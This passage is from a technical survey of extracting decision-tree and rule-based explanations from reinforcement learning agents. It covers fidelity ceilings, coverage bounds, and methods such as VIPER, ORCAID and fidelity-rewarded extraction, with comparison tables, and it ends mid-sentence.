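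States that the tree never reaches have $x_{s,a} = 0$ for every action, so they don't affect the sum, and the solver gains nothing by adding a test for them. The tree's action in those states can therefore be arbitrary. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) treats policies as equivalent if they differ only in states they never reach, since their values are identical. *In Search of Trees* (2024) uses the same fact to skip redundant trees. If running a tree with the test "is the feature at least 1?" never produces a feature value between 1 and 2, changing the threshold to 2 would produce exactly the same run, so the search skips the tree with threshold 2.

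Vos and Verwer compared their direct search with VIPER on 13 tasks with between 16 and 2,424 states, including grid worlds, blackjack, inventory management and traffic lights. Trees had a depth of at most 3, and so at most eight rules, and each run could take up to two hours. VIPER's teacher was an exact optimal policy instead of a neural network. The direct search earned a higher average return than VIPER on eight tasks, the same on three and a lower one on two. It proved its tree optimal on seven tasks. The table gives some of the returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an unrestricted optimal policy scores 1.

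| Task | States | VIPER | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In frozen lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid and has to avoid holes. Vos and Verwer plotted 10,000 runs on the largest grid. VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves for the right side, which the optimal teacher often visits but the tree never reached. That left too few leaves for the left side, where the agent following the tree fell into holes. The direct search used its leaves for the states that its own tree reaches.

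This doesn't explain every gap in the table. XOR is designed so that no single test helps much by itself, which makes it hard for algorithms like CART that choose one test at a time. On tic-tac-toe, two hours of direct search weren't enough to catch up with VIPER. The method also needs the full description of the task, and Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) write in *dtControl 2+ε* that it doesn't scale beyond depth 3. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) uses a different method to look for optimal small trees.

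Leaves that the tree never reaches have no use when the tree is the controller, but they are some of its most useful rules for explaining the teacher, because they describe what the teacher often does. An analyst who counted how often each rule fired while the *tree* played would find zero for these leaves and might delete them.

| | The tree reaches the rule's states | The tree never reaches them |
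|---|---|---|
| **The agent reaches them** | The rule has coverage and also affects the closed-loop test | The rule has coverage but looks unused when the tree plays, as in frozen lake |
| **The agent never reaches them** | The rule looks important when the tree plays, but the agent never executes it | Neither the agent nor the tree executes the rule |

### What a count of zero proves

Even with the right episodes, a count of zero doesn't prove that the agent never executes a rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the rule's conditions hold at least once in an episode. The chance that they never hold in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

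$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the rule never fires in 10,000 episodes, it may still apply in up to 0.03% of episodes, or about one in 3,300. At 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$ for $n$ episodes, or 0.046% here.

Drug-safety researchers call this the *rule of three* and use it for side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The corresponding questions about a rule are whether any test episodes included situations where the rule could apply, and how many did.

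The number $n$ has to count episodes, because decisions within an episode depend on each other. Ten thousand episodes of 100 steps therefore give a bound of three in 10,000 episodes, not three in a million decisions. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. If 200 of the 10,000 episodes took place in fog, the rule may still apply in up to 1.5% of foggy episodes. If none did, the test provides no evidence about fog.

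In a large tree, many rules can also go unused in a test by chance. Suppose a tree has 100 rules that each apply in one episode out of 10,000. In a test of 10,000 episodes, about 37 of these rules will never apply. Together, those 37 rules apply in about 0.37% of episodes, which is twelve times the 0.03% bound for a single rule. A safer procedure is to identify the unused rules in one batch of episodes and then run a new batch. If none of them applies in $n$ new episodes, $3/n$ is a valid bound for the whole group.

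Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they screen many rare candidates. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* applied the $3/n$ calculation to 981 possible liver-cancer markers that had not appeared in normal tissue. The data supported the absence of only 8 of them.

### Rules for rare emergencies

A bound of 0.03% is low enough to ignore for most rules, but not for one that prevents a disaster. Suppose a driving agent has to brake for an object on the road once in 5,000 episodes, and a tree fitted partly to artificial states has a rule for this. The chance that the situation never comes up in 10,000 test episodes is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. If it never comes up and the analyst deletes the rule, fidelity on the test episodes doesn't change. But over a million episodes the agent will brake about 200 times for a reason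 missing from the rules, and the tree may not brake if it replaces the agent.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, found that visit counts alone are a poor guide to which nodes can be removed. Their method runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and tries removing the least visited ones. Some of these were crucial for reward, so the method runs the smaller tree after each removal and undoes the removal if the reward falls too far.

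That check works for nodes that matter in ordinary episodes, but it can't protect a rule that never fires in the test runs, because removing the rule doesn't change the reward. Even if the rule fires once, its effect may be too small to distinguish from noise. In their version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the unpruned tree's average reward was 236.5, with a spread of 95.5. A rule that saves 500 points once in 5,000 episodes raises the average by only 0.1. Their counts also come from the tree's own play, so they don't show which rules the original agent doesn't use.

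*Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020) goes further than a test run by giving a high-probability bound on how much performance a policy loses if it acts randomly in rarely visited states. The bound covers only performance, and a rule that doesn't affect the return can still be the only one that describes a rare decision.

With a complete model of the task, a program can prove that a state is unreachable. Kinská and colleagues use such proofs to shrink trees for known Markov decision processes. In one example, a robot must cross a hillside and has a 10% chance of sliding south on each move. An exact tree for the best policy had 33 nodes. Removing states whose decisions provably don't matter, including some that the policy never reaches, reduced it to 21 nodes without any loss.

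The same tool can weight states by how often they appear in simulated runs, but Kinská and colleagues warn that giving unsampled states a weight of zero can make the resulting tree worse than the user allowed. Their variant gives these states a weight of one millionth, so the tree still has to fit them, but they hardly influence which tests it uses.

Most deep reinforcement learning agents work in environments that are too large or too poorly understood for such proofs. The analyst can instead start the environment in states that meet the rule's conditions and record what the agent does. For the emergency rule, this means placing an object in front of the car a few hundred times. The analyst can then measure the rule's accuracy without waiting for the situation to occur. These tests don't measure coverage, so the rule should stay in the list with a note such as "no firings in 10,000 episodes;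 at most 0.03% of episodes".

### Showing coverage to the reader

Few printed rule lists include coverage, but *AutoDOViz* (Weidele, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that shows it. The tool trains agents for business problems such as managing a bakery's stock, then fits if-then rules to the recorded states and actions. It draws a coverage chart next to each rule and a map in which each area's size reflects a rule's weight.

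These rules form an ordered list instead of a tree. The first rule covers the largest group of records, the second covers as many as possible of those left over, and so on. Unlike in a decision tree, a later rule's conditions may hold for far more records than the rule covers, because earlier rules already cover some of them.

The charts are also a limited test for unexecuted rules, because the coverage comes from the same records that produced the rules and can't show whether a rule applies in new episodes. Users choose a range of up to 20 episodes, and Weidele and colleagues warn that early ones may not represent the final agent. A situation that never came up in 20 episodes could still occur in up to 14% of episodes. The paper doesn't mention a similar chart for accuracy, and without one a reader can't tell whether the agent follows a rule or often breaks it. Weidele and colleagues tested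 the tool with 13 data scientists, but none of the listed tasks involved reading the rules, so the study doesn't show whether coverage charts help people judge them.

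## Finding frequent decisions that no rule states

An agent may often make a decision that no rule states, and counting how often each rule fires won't reveal it. Since some rule applies in every state, a decision is missing when the rule that covers it gives a different action. The share of the agent's visited states where this happens is one minus the fidelity. That number doesn't show whether the missing decisions are scattered over hundreds of unrelated situations or mostly belong to one habit.

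Suppose a cleaning robot remembers which parts of the floor it has cleaned, and an analyst fits a tree to the robot's decisions using only its obstacle sensor reading as input.

| Sensor reading | Share of all decisions | Robot moves forward | Robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Obstacle beside the robot | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| Obstacle ahead | 20% | 0% | 100% |

The tree's rules are to turn if there is an obstacle ahead and to move forward otherwise. But turns make up 46% of the robot's decisions, and more than half of them happen with nothing ahead. Turning on clear floor accounts for 20% of all decisions, as many as the rule for obstacles ahead covers. No rule states it, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the robot turns only when something blocks its way.

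### How a frequent decision disappears

A leaf outputs only its most common action, so it can leave out up to half of its decisions when there are two actions, and up to five-sixths when there are six, as in Wumpus World. An action gets a rule only if it is the most common one in some leaf, however often the agent takes it overall. If an agent shoots 30% of the time in every kind of situation and moves the other 70%, its tree has no rule for shooting. In Wumpus World, the logic agent's tree also has no rule for shooting. The explorative agent's tree does have one, because shooting was the most common action in cells with both a breeze and a stench when the agent saw no glitter and carried no gold.

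Majority voting causes no errors in a leaf where the agent always takes the same action. A leaf may contain a mixture of actions for three reasons.

The tree may be too small to separate the actions. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, fitted trees to agents for CartPole, mountain car and LunarLander. The trees' average fidelity was 75.7% at depth 2, 80.9% at depth 3 and 84.1% at depth 5. The extra leaves in the deeper trees added rules for decisions that the smaller trees had left out.

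The tree may also lack an input that the agent uses. On clear floor, the cleaning robot turns when its memory records the area ahead as already cleaned, but the tree has no access to that memory. In Wumpus World, the missing inputs are position and direction. States that differ only in a missing input always end up in the same leaf, so a larger tree doesn't help.

Finally, the agent's choices may be partly random. Some agents sample each action from a probability distribution, and analysts sometimes leave exploration on while recording. The agent can then take different actions on identical inputs, which a tree with one action per leaf can't reproduce.

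### The fidelity ceiling

An analyst can calculate how much fidelity the tree's inputs allow before fitting any tree. Let $x$ be one combination of values of the tree's input features, $p(x)$ the share of the agent's decisions with that combination, and $q(a \mid x)$ the share of those decisions in which the agent takes action $a$. The tree gives the same action $T(x)$ every time $x$ occurs, so it matches the agent in a share $q(T(x) \mid x)$ of these decisions. The best it can do is choose the agent's most common action. Averaging over all combinations gives the fidelity ceiling,

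$$F^* = \sum_x p(x)\,\max_a q(a \mid x).$$

For the cleaning robot, this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.74. The tree above matches 74% of the robot's decisions, which is the most any tree with these inputs can match.

The ceiling separates the missing decisions by cause. A tree with a separate leaf for every combination of input values reaches the ceiling, so a tree that falls short of it is too small, uses badly chosen tests, or was trained on different states. The gap between the ceiling and 100% comes from missing inputs and randomness.

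To separate the effect of missing inputs from that of randomness, the analyst can calculate a second ceiling using everything the agent receives, including its memory. For an agent that samples its actions, this ceiling is the average probability of its most likely action across the states it visits. For a deterministic agent, it is 100%. If the cleaning robot is deterministic, missing inputs account for the whole 26-point gap. If its second ceiling is 90%, randomness accounts for 10 points and missing inputs for 16.

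Estimates from small samples are too high on average. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and a certain combination of feature values appears only twice in the log. Half the time, both records show the same action, and the estimated share of the most common action is 100%. Otherwise it is 50%. The average estimate is therefore 75%, although the true share is 50%. With continuous features, hardly any combination occurs twice, so the estimated ceiling is close to 100% regardless of how the agent chooses its actions.

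It is safer to find the most common action for each combination in one half of the episodes and count the matches in the other half. For continuous features, the analyst can train a model too large to read, such as a random forest, to predict the agent's actions from the tree's inputs. If the forest matches the agent much more often than the tree does on new episodes, the tree is too small. If it doesn't, the tree may still be too small, because a forest can also fit badly. In the power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds, the forest matched the agent less often than the tree did.

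### What the ceiling shows about the Wumpus World trees

The trees of Pawlicki and colleagues missed about 30% of their agents' decisions. The depth limit didn't cause these misses, because there were only seven yes-or-no features. The minimum of ten records per leaf is a more plausible cause, but it can't have caused many of them.

Any two combinations of features differ in at least one feature. If both have ten or more records, a test on that feature leaves at least ten on each side, so the algorithm can separate them. Only combinations with nine records or fewer can fail to get their own leaf. There are 128 possible combinations, so those with nine records or fewer hold at most 128 × 9 = 1,152 records in total. The tree was trained on 80% of the memory agent's roughly 200,000 records, or about 160,000. If the algorithm kept splitting as long as the limits allowed, the leaf minimum lowered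 the tree's fidelity on its training data by at most about 0.7 percentage points.

Missing inputs and randomness must therefore explain nearly all of the lost 30%. The logic agent makes no random choices, so missing inputs must be the cause for it. For the learned agents, missing inputs would still account for about 22 points even if exploration during recording caused the other 8.

Stieger's depth-5 trees for LunarLander also matched their agents in about 70% of decisions, but probably for a different reason. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, and LunarLander's observations are continuous, so a deeper tree could have separated many more states. Tree size is therefore the more likely explanation, and fitting a deeper tree would test it.

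### Collecting and ranking the disagreements

The ceiling shows how many decisions are missing but not which ones. To find them, the analyst can go through the disagreements:

1. Record new episodes of the agent with exploration off. Save everything the agent receives, not only the tree's features.
2. Run every state through the tree and keep those where the tree and the agent choose different actions.
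3. Group them by the combination of the tree's features and the agent's action. If the features are continuous, group them by leaf and action.
4. Divide the size of each group by the number of all recorded decisions, and rank the groups.
5. For the largest groups, compare these decisions with those in which the agent followed the same rule, and look for anything in the saved data that differs.

For the cleaning robot, the search finds that all the missing decisions fall into two groups: turning on clear floor (20% of all decisions) and turning beside an obstacle (6%). Step 5 would show that the turns on clear floor happen next to areas the robot has already cleaned.

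The share of records covered by the least-used rule in the printed list is a useful threshold for deciding which groups of unstated decisions to report. The memory agent's two rules for moving forward after a bump cover about 0.45% of its records, while decisions that no rule states make up about 30%. Any group of unstated decisions larger than 0.45% belongs in the list at least as much as those two rules do.

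Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues built a search of this kind into their extraction method in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021). Their agent played a level of a Mario game with six possible actions. They first extracted an ordered list of ten rules, in which a rule applies only if no earlier one does. To keep the rules readable, they used only the part of the screen above and in front of Mario, deliberately leaving out some of the agent's inputs. Seven rules had Mario jump. Jumping was usually the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, and the rules didn't make him do so often enough.

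They then let the agent play again and noted which rule applied at each step. Whenever the rule's action differed from the agent's, they stored the state and the agent's action under that rule. They searched these records for exceptions to the rules. One of the jumping rules gained an exception with seven conditions, under which Mario moves right. The refined rules and the agent scored about the same over 50 episodes each.

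Exceptions appear beneath their general rule, so a reader can see both the usual action and the departures from it. But Coppens and colleagues mixed the disagreements with a balancing set of records that the rules had already got right, so the number of records behind an exception doesn't show how often the agent makes that decision. That frequency has to be counted in the original log.

### Mining the agent's records without a tree

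What disagreements reveal is limited by the features used to group them, and the disagreements depend on the particular tree. Another approach is to search the agent's records directly for frequent patterns. An *association rule* links a set of conditions to an action that often accompanies them. Unlike a tree's rules, association rules can overlap, and rules with the same conditions can give different actions, so an action can have a rule even where another action is more common.

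*Explaining the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents using Association Rules*, by Parham, de Lille and Cappart, applies the method to three deep Q-networks that play the fighting game Street Fighter II Turbo. All three agents received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. One also earned rewards for damaging its opponent, another lost reward for being hurt, and the third had both incentives. Each agent played 10,000 games, which gave about 100,000 records, and the researchers divided quantities such as health and distance into broad bands.

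Each rule has a support, a confidence and a lift. *Support* is the share of all decisions in which the conditions hold and the agent takes the action. *Confidence* is how often the agent takes the action when the conditions hold, which is the rule's accuracy. *Lift* is the confidence divided by the action's share of all decisions. A lift above 1 means the agent takes the action more often than usual when the conditions hold. For the cleaning robot, "if the floor is clear, turn" has a support of 20%, a confidence of 40% and a lift of 0.40/0.46, or 0.87.

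Parham and colleagues rank their rules by lift, which is the wrong order for finding frequent decisions. The robot's most common missing decision would never reach the top of such a list, because its lift is below 1. The top rule for their aggressive agent predicts a hard punch from a crouch and has a lift of 39.67. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, this punch makes up at most 1/39.67, or 2.5%, of the agent's decisions. They also required a support of at least 1%, so the pattern may be typical of the agent's style, but it accounts for only 1% to 2.5% of decisions.

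(The formula for lift in the paper leaves out the total number of records. With these data it could not give a value above about 0.001, so the reported lifts must come from the usual formula.)

Ranking patterns by support, meaning how often they occur, is better for finding frequent decisions, but it favours vague patterns because removing a condition never lowers support. For the cleaning robot, the pattern with the highest support is "move forward", with no conditions. An analyst can avoid this by comparing only patterns with the same number of conditions, then checking which of the most common ones the tree gets wrong.

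In *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, Alicioglu and Sun looked for habits in Pong that extend over several steps. They turned each time step into a five-letter word, with letters for the ball's horizontal position, the ball's vertical position, the paddle's position, the action and the reward. They then counted how often each word occurred. The most common word for their deep Q-network occurred 68 times in one game. This word represents a step in which the ball is at the bottom right, the paddle is in the third of four bands from the top, and the agent chooses "fire", which doesn't move the paddle.

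Tracing the ball back over six steps showed that it often arrived by the same route. The agent kept its paddle in place and scored 18 of its 21 points on this route in one game and 20 in another. Even if a tree had a correct rule for each of these steps, a reader would not learn from the rules that the agent wins by repeating the same rally. The counts may not be typical, because they come from only two games per agent.

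During such rallies, the agent sometimes chose "fire" and sometimes "do nothing". Neither moves the paddle, so Alicioglu and Sun treated both as "stay still". An analyst should merge actions with the same effect before ranking disagreements. Otherwise, some of the top-ranked disagreements may have no effect on the game.

### Choices between equally good actions

Actions can also have different effects and still be equally good. Coppens and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach the top right corner of a 20×20 grid, where moving up and moving right are equally good in most cells. If an analyst records only one action per state, the rules have to reproduce choices that may be arbitrary.

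The fidelity ceiling can then be low even for a very simple policy. "Go up or right" describes almost everything the agent does. Suppose it visits every cell equally often and chooses between up and right with equal probability whenever both are equally good. If we ignore the original grid's few muddy cells, both moves are best in 361 of the 399 cells other than the goal, and only one is best in the 38 along the top and right edges. Even a tree given the exact coordinates can match at most (361 × 0.5 + 38)/399, or about 55%, of the agent's decisions.

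Coppens and colleagues therefore give each state a set of acceptable actions. If $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the set is

$$L(s) = \{a : \pi(s,a) \ge \tau \max_{a'} \pi(s,a')\}.$$

They chose τ = 0.9, so an action belongs to the set if its probability is at least 90% of the highest. They adapted CN2, an algorithm that builds a list of rules one at a time, to count a rule as correct whenever its action is in the set. Ordinary CN2, trained on a random choice among the best actions, divided the grid into several areas. The adapted version needed two rules: go right until the right edge, then go up. Its first list did not account for the mud, and the refinement step added exceptions for the cells around it.

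The analyst can use the same sets to sort the missing decisions. If the tree's action is in $L(s)$, the disagreement is a near-tie, which the analyst can report separately but shouldn't omit. If the agent chooses at random between up and right, the rule "right" leaves out half of what it does, and "up or right" would be more accurate. If the network consistently ranks up slightly above right in some cells, "right" is wrong for those cells. The mistake doesn't affect the return, but a reader who uses the rules to predict the agent's path will predict the wrong one.

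Coppens and colleagues suggest that the same formula also works with Q-values, but it can fail. In their grid, each step subtracts 1 point, so without discounting, the best action in a cell ten steps from the goal has a value of −10. The threshold is 90% of that, or −9, which even the best action doesn't reach, so the set of equally good actions is empty. When values are positive, the formula can accept worse actions. For the empty-handed corridor robot in cell 3, moving right has a value of 13 and a pointless grab 12. The threshold is 11.7, so the grab counts as equally good. A fixed margin, such as 0.1 points below the best value, avoids both problems.

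### Showing how certain the agent was in each leaf

A mixed leaf may contain near-ties, or it may contain decisions that depend on something the tree doesn't receive. The agent's certainty helps to tell these apart. Stieger calculates it for every decision. If the agent outputs probabilities, its certainty is the highest of them. For a deep Q-network, he first converts the Q-values into positive numbers that add up to one,

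$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}},$$

and takes the largest.

Stieger gave more weight to decisions the agent was certain about when choosing where the tree should split. This made no significant difference to average fidelity, which was 80.3% with the weights and 80.2% without them. Certainty can be more useful after the tree is finished, when an analyst can average it over the decisions in each leaf and print it next to the rule's coverage and accuracy.

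The cleaning robot's rule for clear floor is 60% accurate. If the robot's average certainty in that leaf is 99%, it strongly prefers one action each time, but the tree is too small or lacks the input that determines which one. If its average certainty is also 60%, the robot was choosing almost at random, and no extra feature will make the rule much more accurate. For an agent that draws actions from its probabilities, a rule's expected accuracy can't exceed the average certainty in its leaf, so the difference between them shows how much accuracy the rule loses to tree size and missing inputs.

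For deep Q-networks, certainty depends on the scale of the rewards. The corridor robot's values of 13, 12 and 11 give a certainty of about 67%. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the certainty to more than 99.9%, although the robot behaves the same. Certainties can therefore be compared between leaves of one agent's tree, but not between agents with different rewards.

### Patterns inside the network

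Pawlicki and colleagues warn that the rules may miss "neural decision patterns". The term could mean choices that the agent often makes or calculations that its network often performs. Recorded observations and actions show only the choices. Even a rule set with perfect fidelity could leave out every intermediate step the network takes to reach a choice.

To look for those steps, researchers can fit trees to parts of the network. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* for a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The network learned from sequences of random legal moves, without rewards or the goal of winning, so it isn't a reinforcement learning agent. But researchers could also apply the method to an agent's network.

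Each of their trees predicts one neuron's activity from the contents of every square, the last move and the pieces that move flipped. At depth 4, the trees' predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons examined in layer 5. The paths to the leaves that predict the highest activity can be read as rules, such as one for a neuron that becomes active when a particular diagonal makes a move legal.

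A good prediction doesn't prove that the network uses the neuron this way, so Singh and colleagues also intervened on the network. For each square, they picked a pattern of pieces that makes a move there legal, set the neurons matching that pattern to zero, and measured how far the network's probability for the move fell. As a control, they did the same in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the test positions and 7.9% of the controls.

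So the neurons do contribute to the predictions their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the test positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other mechanisms for predicting the move. Their trees also have some of the same limits as trees fitted to an agent's choices. For example, a tree of depth 4 may not be able to represent a neuron that responds only when five conditions all hold.

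## Closing the gap, and what it costs in size and clarity

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason the rules and the agent differ. If the tree lacks an input that the agent uses, making the tree bigger doesn't help, and adding the input helps only if the tree is large enough to test it. Most remedies also make the rules more numerous or harder to read.

| Why the rules differ from the agent | Remedy | Cost to the reader |
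|---|---|---|
| The tree lacks an input | Add it, or a readable version of it | More features to learn, and a program that computes them and may be wrong |
| Tests on one feature fit the agent's decision boundaries badly | Test weighted sums of features | Fewer rules, but each requires arithmetic |
| The fitting method aims for a high return | Reward agreement with the agent | Some rules describe choices that hardly matter |
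| The tree is too small | Add leaves, then prune | Hundreds of rules, or new gaps where pruning removed some |
| The rules depend on which episodes were recorded | Refit the tree many times and mark the rules that recur | Some decisions have no dependable rule |

### Better inputs

Missing inputs limit a tree's fidelity, so adding the right one can raise the ceiling a great deal. The cleaning robot's tree matched 74% of the robot's decisions because it tested only the obstacle sensor. Suppose the analyst adds the feature "is the area ahead already clean?" and it explains every turn on clear floor but none of the turns beside obstacles. The ceiling rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 94%, and the tree grows from two rules to four. The rule for obstacles ahead stays the same, but the old rule for moving forward splits into three: move forward beside an obstacle, turn on clear floor if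 the area ahead is already clean, and move forward on clear floor if it isn't. The new rule for turning on clear floor covers the decision the old tree missed most often.

Agents that play from images need a bigger change. A tree fitted to raw pixels produces tests such as "is the pixel in row 40, column 12 brighter than 0.5?", which don't help a reader understand the policy. The analyst can instead write a program that finds the objects on the screen, and fit the tree to their coordinates and speeds. Bastani and colleagues used seven such features for Pong.

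This conversion can lose information. One of the Pong agents described earlier stopped returning the ball once its opponent disappeared from the screen. If the list of objects omits the opponent's paddle, no tree fitted to that list can have a rule about the paddle. The analyst should therefore estimate the fidelity ceiling for the new features before fitting a tree. A high ceiling still doesn't mean that the network computes the same coordinates internally.

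How the analyst expresses a feature also affects the tree's size. Suppose a Pong agent moves its paddle up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle, and both heights are whole numbers from 1 to 10. A tree that tests one height at a time has to follow the diagonal boundary in steps, and it needs at least 19 leaves to match the agent everywhere. If the analyst adds the difference between the two heights as a feature, the tree needs only two leaves.

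### Weighted sums and formulas in the leaves

An analyst who doesn't know which combination of features matters can let the algorithm look for it. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, do this for agents whose actions are continuous, such as the force on a car. Their trees use oblique tests (weighted sums of features), and each leaf contains a linear formula for the action instead of a fixed value. The method has three phases:

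1. **Collecting states.** It runs the agent and groups the visited states into clusters. It then picks cluster centres at random, all with the same probability, adds a little noise, and asks the agent for its action at each resulting point.
2. **Growing the tree.** At each node, it tries many random boundaries that pass through recorded states. If the best one isn't accurate enough, an evolutionary search adjusts its weights. The method also drops features from the leaf formulas when they make little difference.
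3. **Merging.** It joins neighbouring regions if a single formula fits both about as well as two separate ones, and then simplifies the conditions.

The second phase scores a boundary by how well a separate formula fits the agent's actions on each side. With $N$ points at the node, $N_L$ on the left and $N_R$ on the right, the score to minimise is

$$\frac{N_L}{N}\,\text{MSE}_L + \frac{N_R}{N}\,\text{MSE}_R.$$

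The three phases run inside a DAgger loop. The loop adds states where the tree's action is far from the agent's, and stops when the return no longer improves or no such states remain.

For mountain car, the result is two rules. If $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity, the first rule applies the force 0.8x + 0.4 and the second applies 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. ORCAID scales continuous features to between 0 and 1, so the first force is always positive, pushing right, and the second is always negative, pushing left, though the strength of each varies. It is harder to tell when each rule applies, because the first covers any state that meets at least one of three conditions, some of which combine position and velocity, and the second covers the rest.

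Rules for tasks with more features are even harder to interpret. One tree for a simulated swimming robot only tests whether a weighted sum of five angles and velocities exceeds 0.4. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues interpret it by looking at the features with the largest weights and posing the robot accordingly in an interactive tool. They conclude that the rule covers the part of the stroke that produces thrust. Their reading is plausible, but most readers couldn't get it from the inequality alone.

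They compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and with Cubist, an older method that tests one feature at a time but also puts linear formulas in its rules. All three used the DAgger loop. Each cell in this table gives the surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's, its mean squared error on test data (multiplied by 1,000), and its size.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
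| Mountain car | 98%, 17, 24 | 99%, 20, 185 | 97%, 22, 49 |
| Pendulum | 92%, 24, 59 | 93%, 37, 1,625 | 95%, 21, 250 |
| Inverted pendulum | 84%, 15, 19 | 85%, 7, 848 | 82%, 8, 27 |
| LunarLander | 90%, 71, 316 | 39%, 102, 4,099 | 88%, 64, 1,161 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 59, 62 | 95%, 58, 2,384 | 101%, 36, 2,761 |
| HalfCheetah | 78%, 51, 3,215 | 47%, 72, 6,032 | 85%, 42, 7,500 |

Cubist has lower error than ORCAID in seven of the nine tasks that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested, although they claim that ORCAID represents the agent more accurately than its competitors. ORCAID's advantage is that its models are smaller than Cubist's in all nine tasks.

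The comparison with ordinary trees exaggerates this advantage. For ORCAID, size is the number of non-zero coefficients plus the number of conditions. For an ordinary tree, each leaf adds the number of features plus the depth of the tree, even though each test uses only one feature. By this measure, a mountain car tree with one test and two leaves has a size of 6. The size of 185 in the table corresponds to a tree with about 26 leaves, which needs only 25 thresholds and 26 output values. ORCAID is still smaller, but by less than the nearly eightfold difference these sizes suggest.

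The formulas in the leaves improve performance considerably. For Pendulum, replacing them with constants in a tree of the same depth lowered the return from 92% to 78% of the agent's. Merging reduced the size from 69 to 59 for Pendulum and from 78 to 62 for Swimmer.

Merging can also hide rules that the agent never executes. The first mountain car rule, for example, joins several regions, and its overall coverage doesn't show whether the agent enters all of them. The analyst should therefore measure coverage for each region before merging. The number of training points in a region can't be used instead, because ORCAID deliberately evens out how often different kinds of state appear.

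It is also unclear whether people find these rules easier to understand. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models, but no people, rate the surrogates. The models preferred ORCAID to ordinary trees in seven tasks and were evenly split in the other two.

### Rewarding agreement, or limiting the lost return

VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive, so it can produce a tree that plays well but often disagrees with the agent. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for disagreement. They score a tree $T$ in state $s$ by

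$$U(s) - \eta\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - T(a \mid s)\big)^2,$$

where $U(s)$ is the discounted return from that state onwards, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ and $T(a \mid s)$ are the probabilities that the agent and the tree give to action $a$. If both are deterministic, the squared term is 1 when exactly one of them chooses $a$ and 0 otherwise. A larger $\eta$ makes agreement count for more.

In practice, the method approximates this score over a limited number of steps. In each round, the agent and the tree share control while the method records new data. The method then fits a new tree, keeps it if it scores better than the old one, and ranks up to ten of the best trees through repeated small tests.

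In the motorway example, the choice of $\eta$ determines which tree is selected. One tree disagreed with the agent in 54 of 1,000 decisions and lost 2,034 points because it never braked. The other disagreed in 80 decisions but lost only 80 points. If each disagreement adds a penalty of $\eta$ points, the first tree has the lower total loss when 2,034 + 54η is less than 80 + 80η, which requires an $\eta$ above about 75. An analyst who chooses such a high value to get a faithful explanation ends up with the tree that has no rule for braking. To avoid this, the penalty could depend on balanced accuracy instead of overall agreement.

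Liu and colleagues tested their method on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, including one with three marines on each side and one with eight. They also used it to fit support vector machines, which are harder to read than small trees.

| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 marines | Games won | Agreement, 8 marines | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
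| Tree, VIPER | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, agreement rewarded | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Support vector machine, agreement rewarded | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the small battle, the new objective raised the tree's agreement with the agent by more than 17 percentage points over DAgger, and the tree won more games. In the large battle, agreement rose by only 2.4 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results there to the large number of input features, which decision trees handle badly. The support vector machine agreed with the agent slightly less often than the tree did but won more than three times as many games, so its disagreements must have been much less harmful. They don't report tree size, so it isn't clear whether the more faithful trees are also harder to read.

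Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, take the opposite approach and limit how much return the tree can lose. Their method puts observations in the same group if the agent's Q-values for them are similar, and then looks for boundaries between the groups. It measures the difference between two lists of Q-values, $q$ and $q'$, by their cosine distance,

$$D(q,q') = 1 - \frac{q \cdot q'}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert q'\rVert}.$$

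For one agent and a balanced tree with at most $L$ leaves, they give a bound on the lost return of the form

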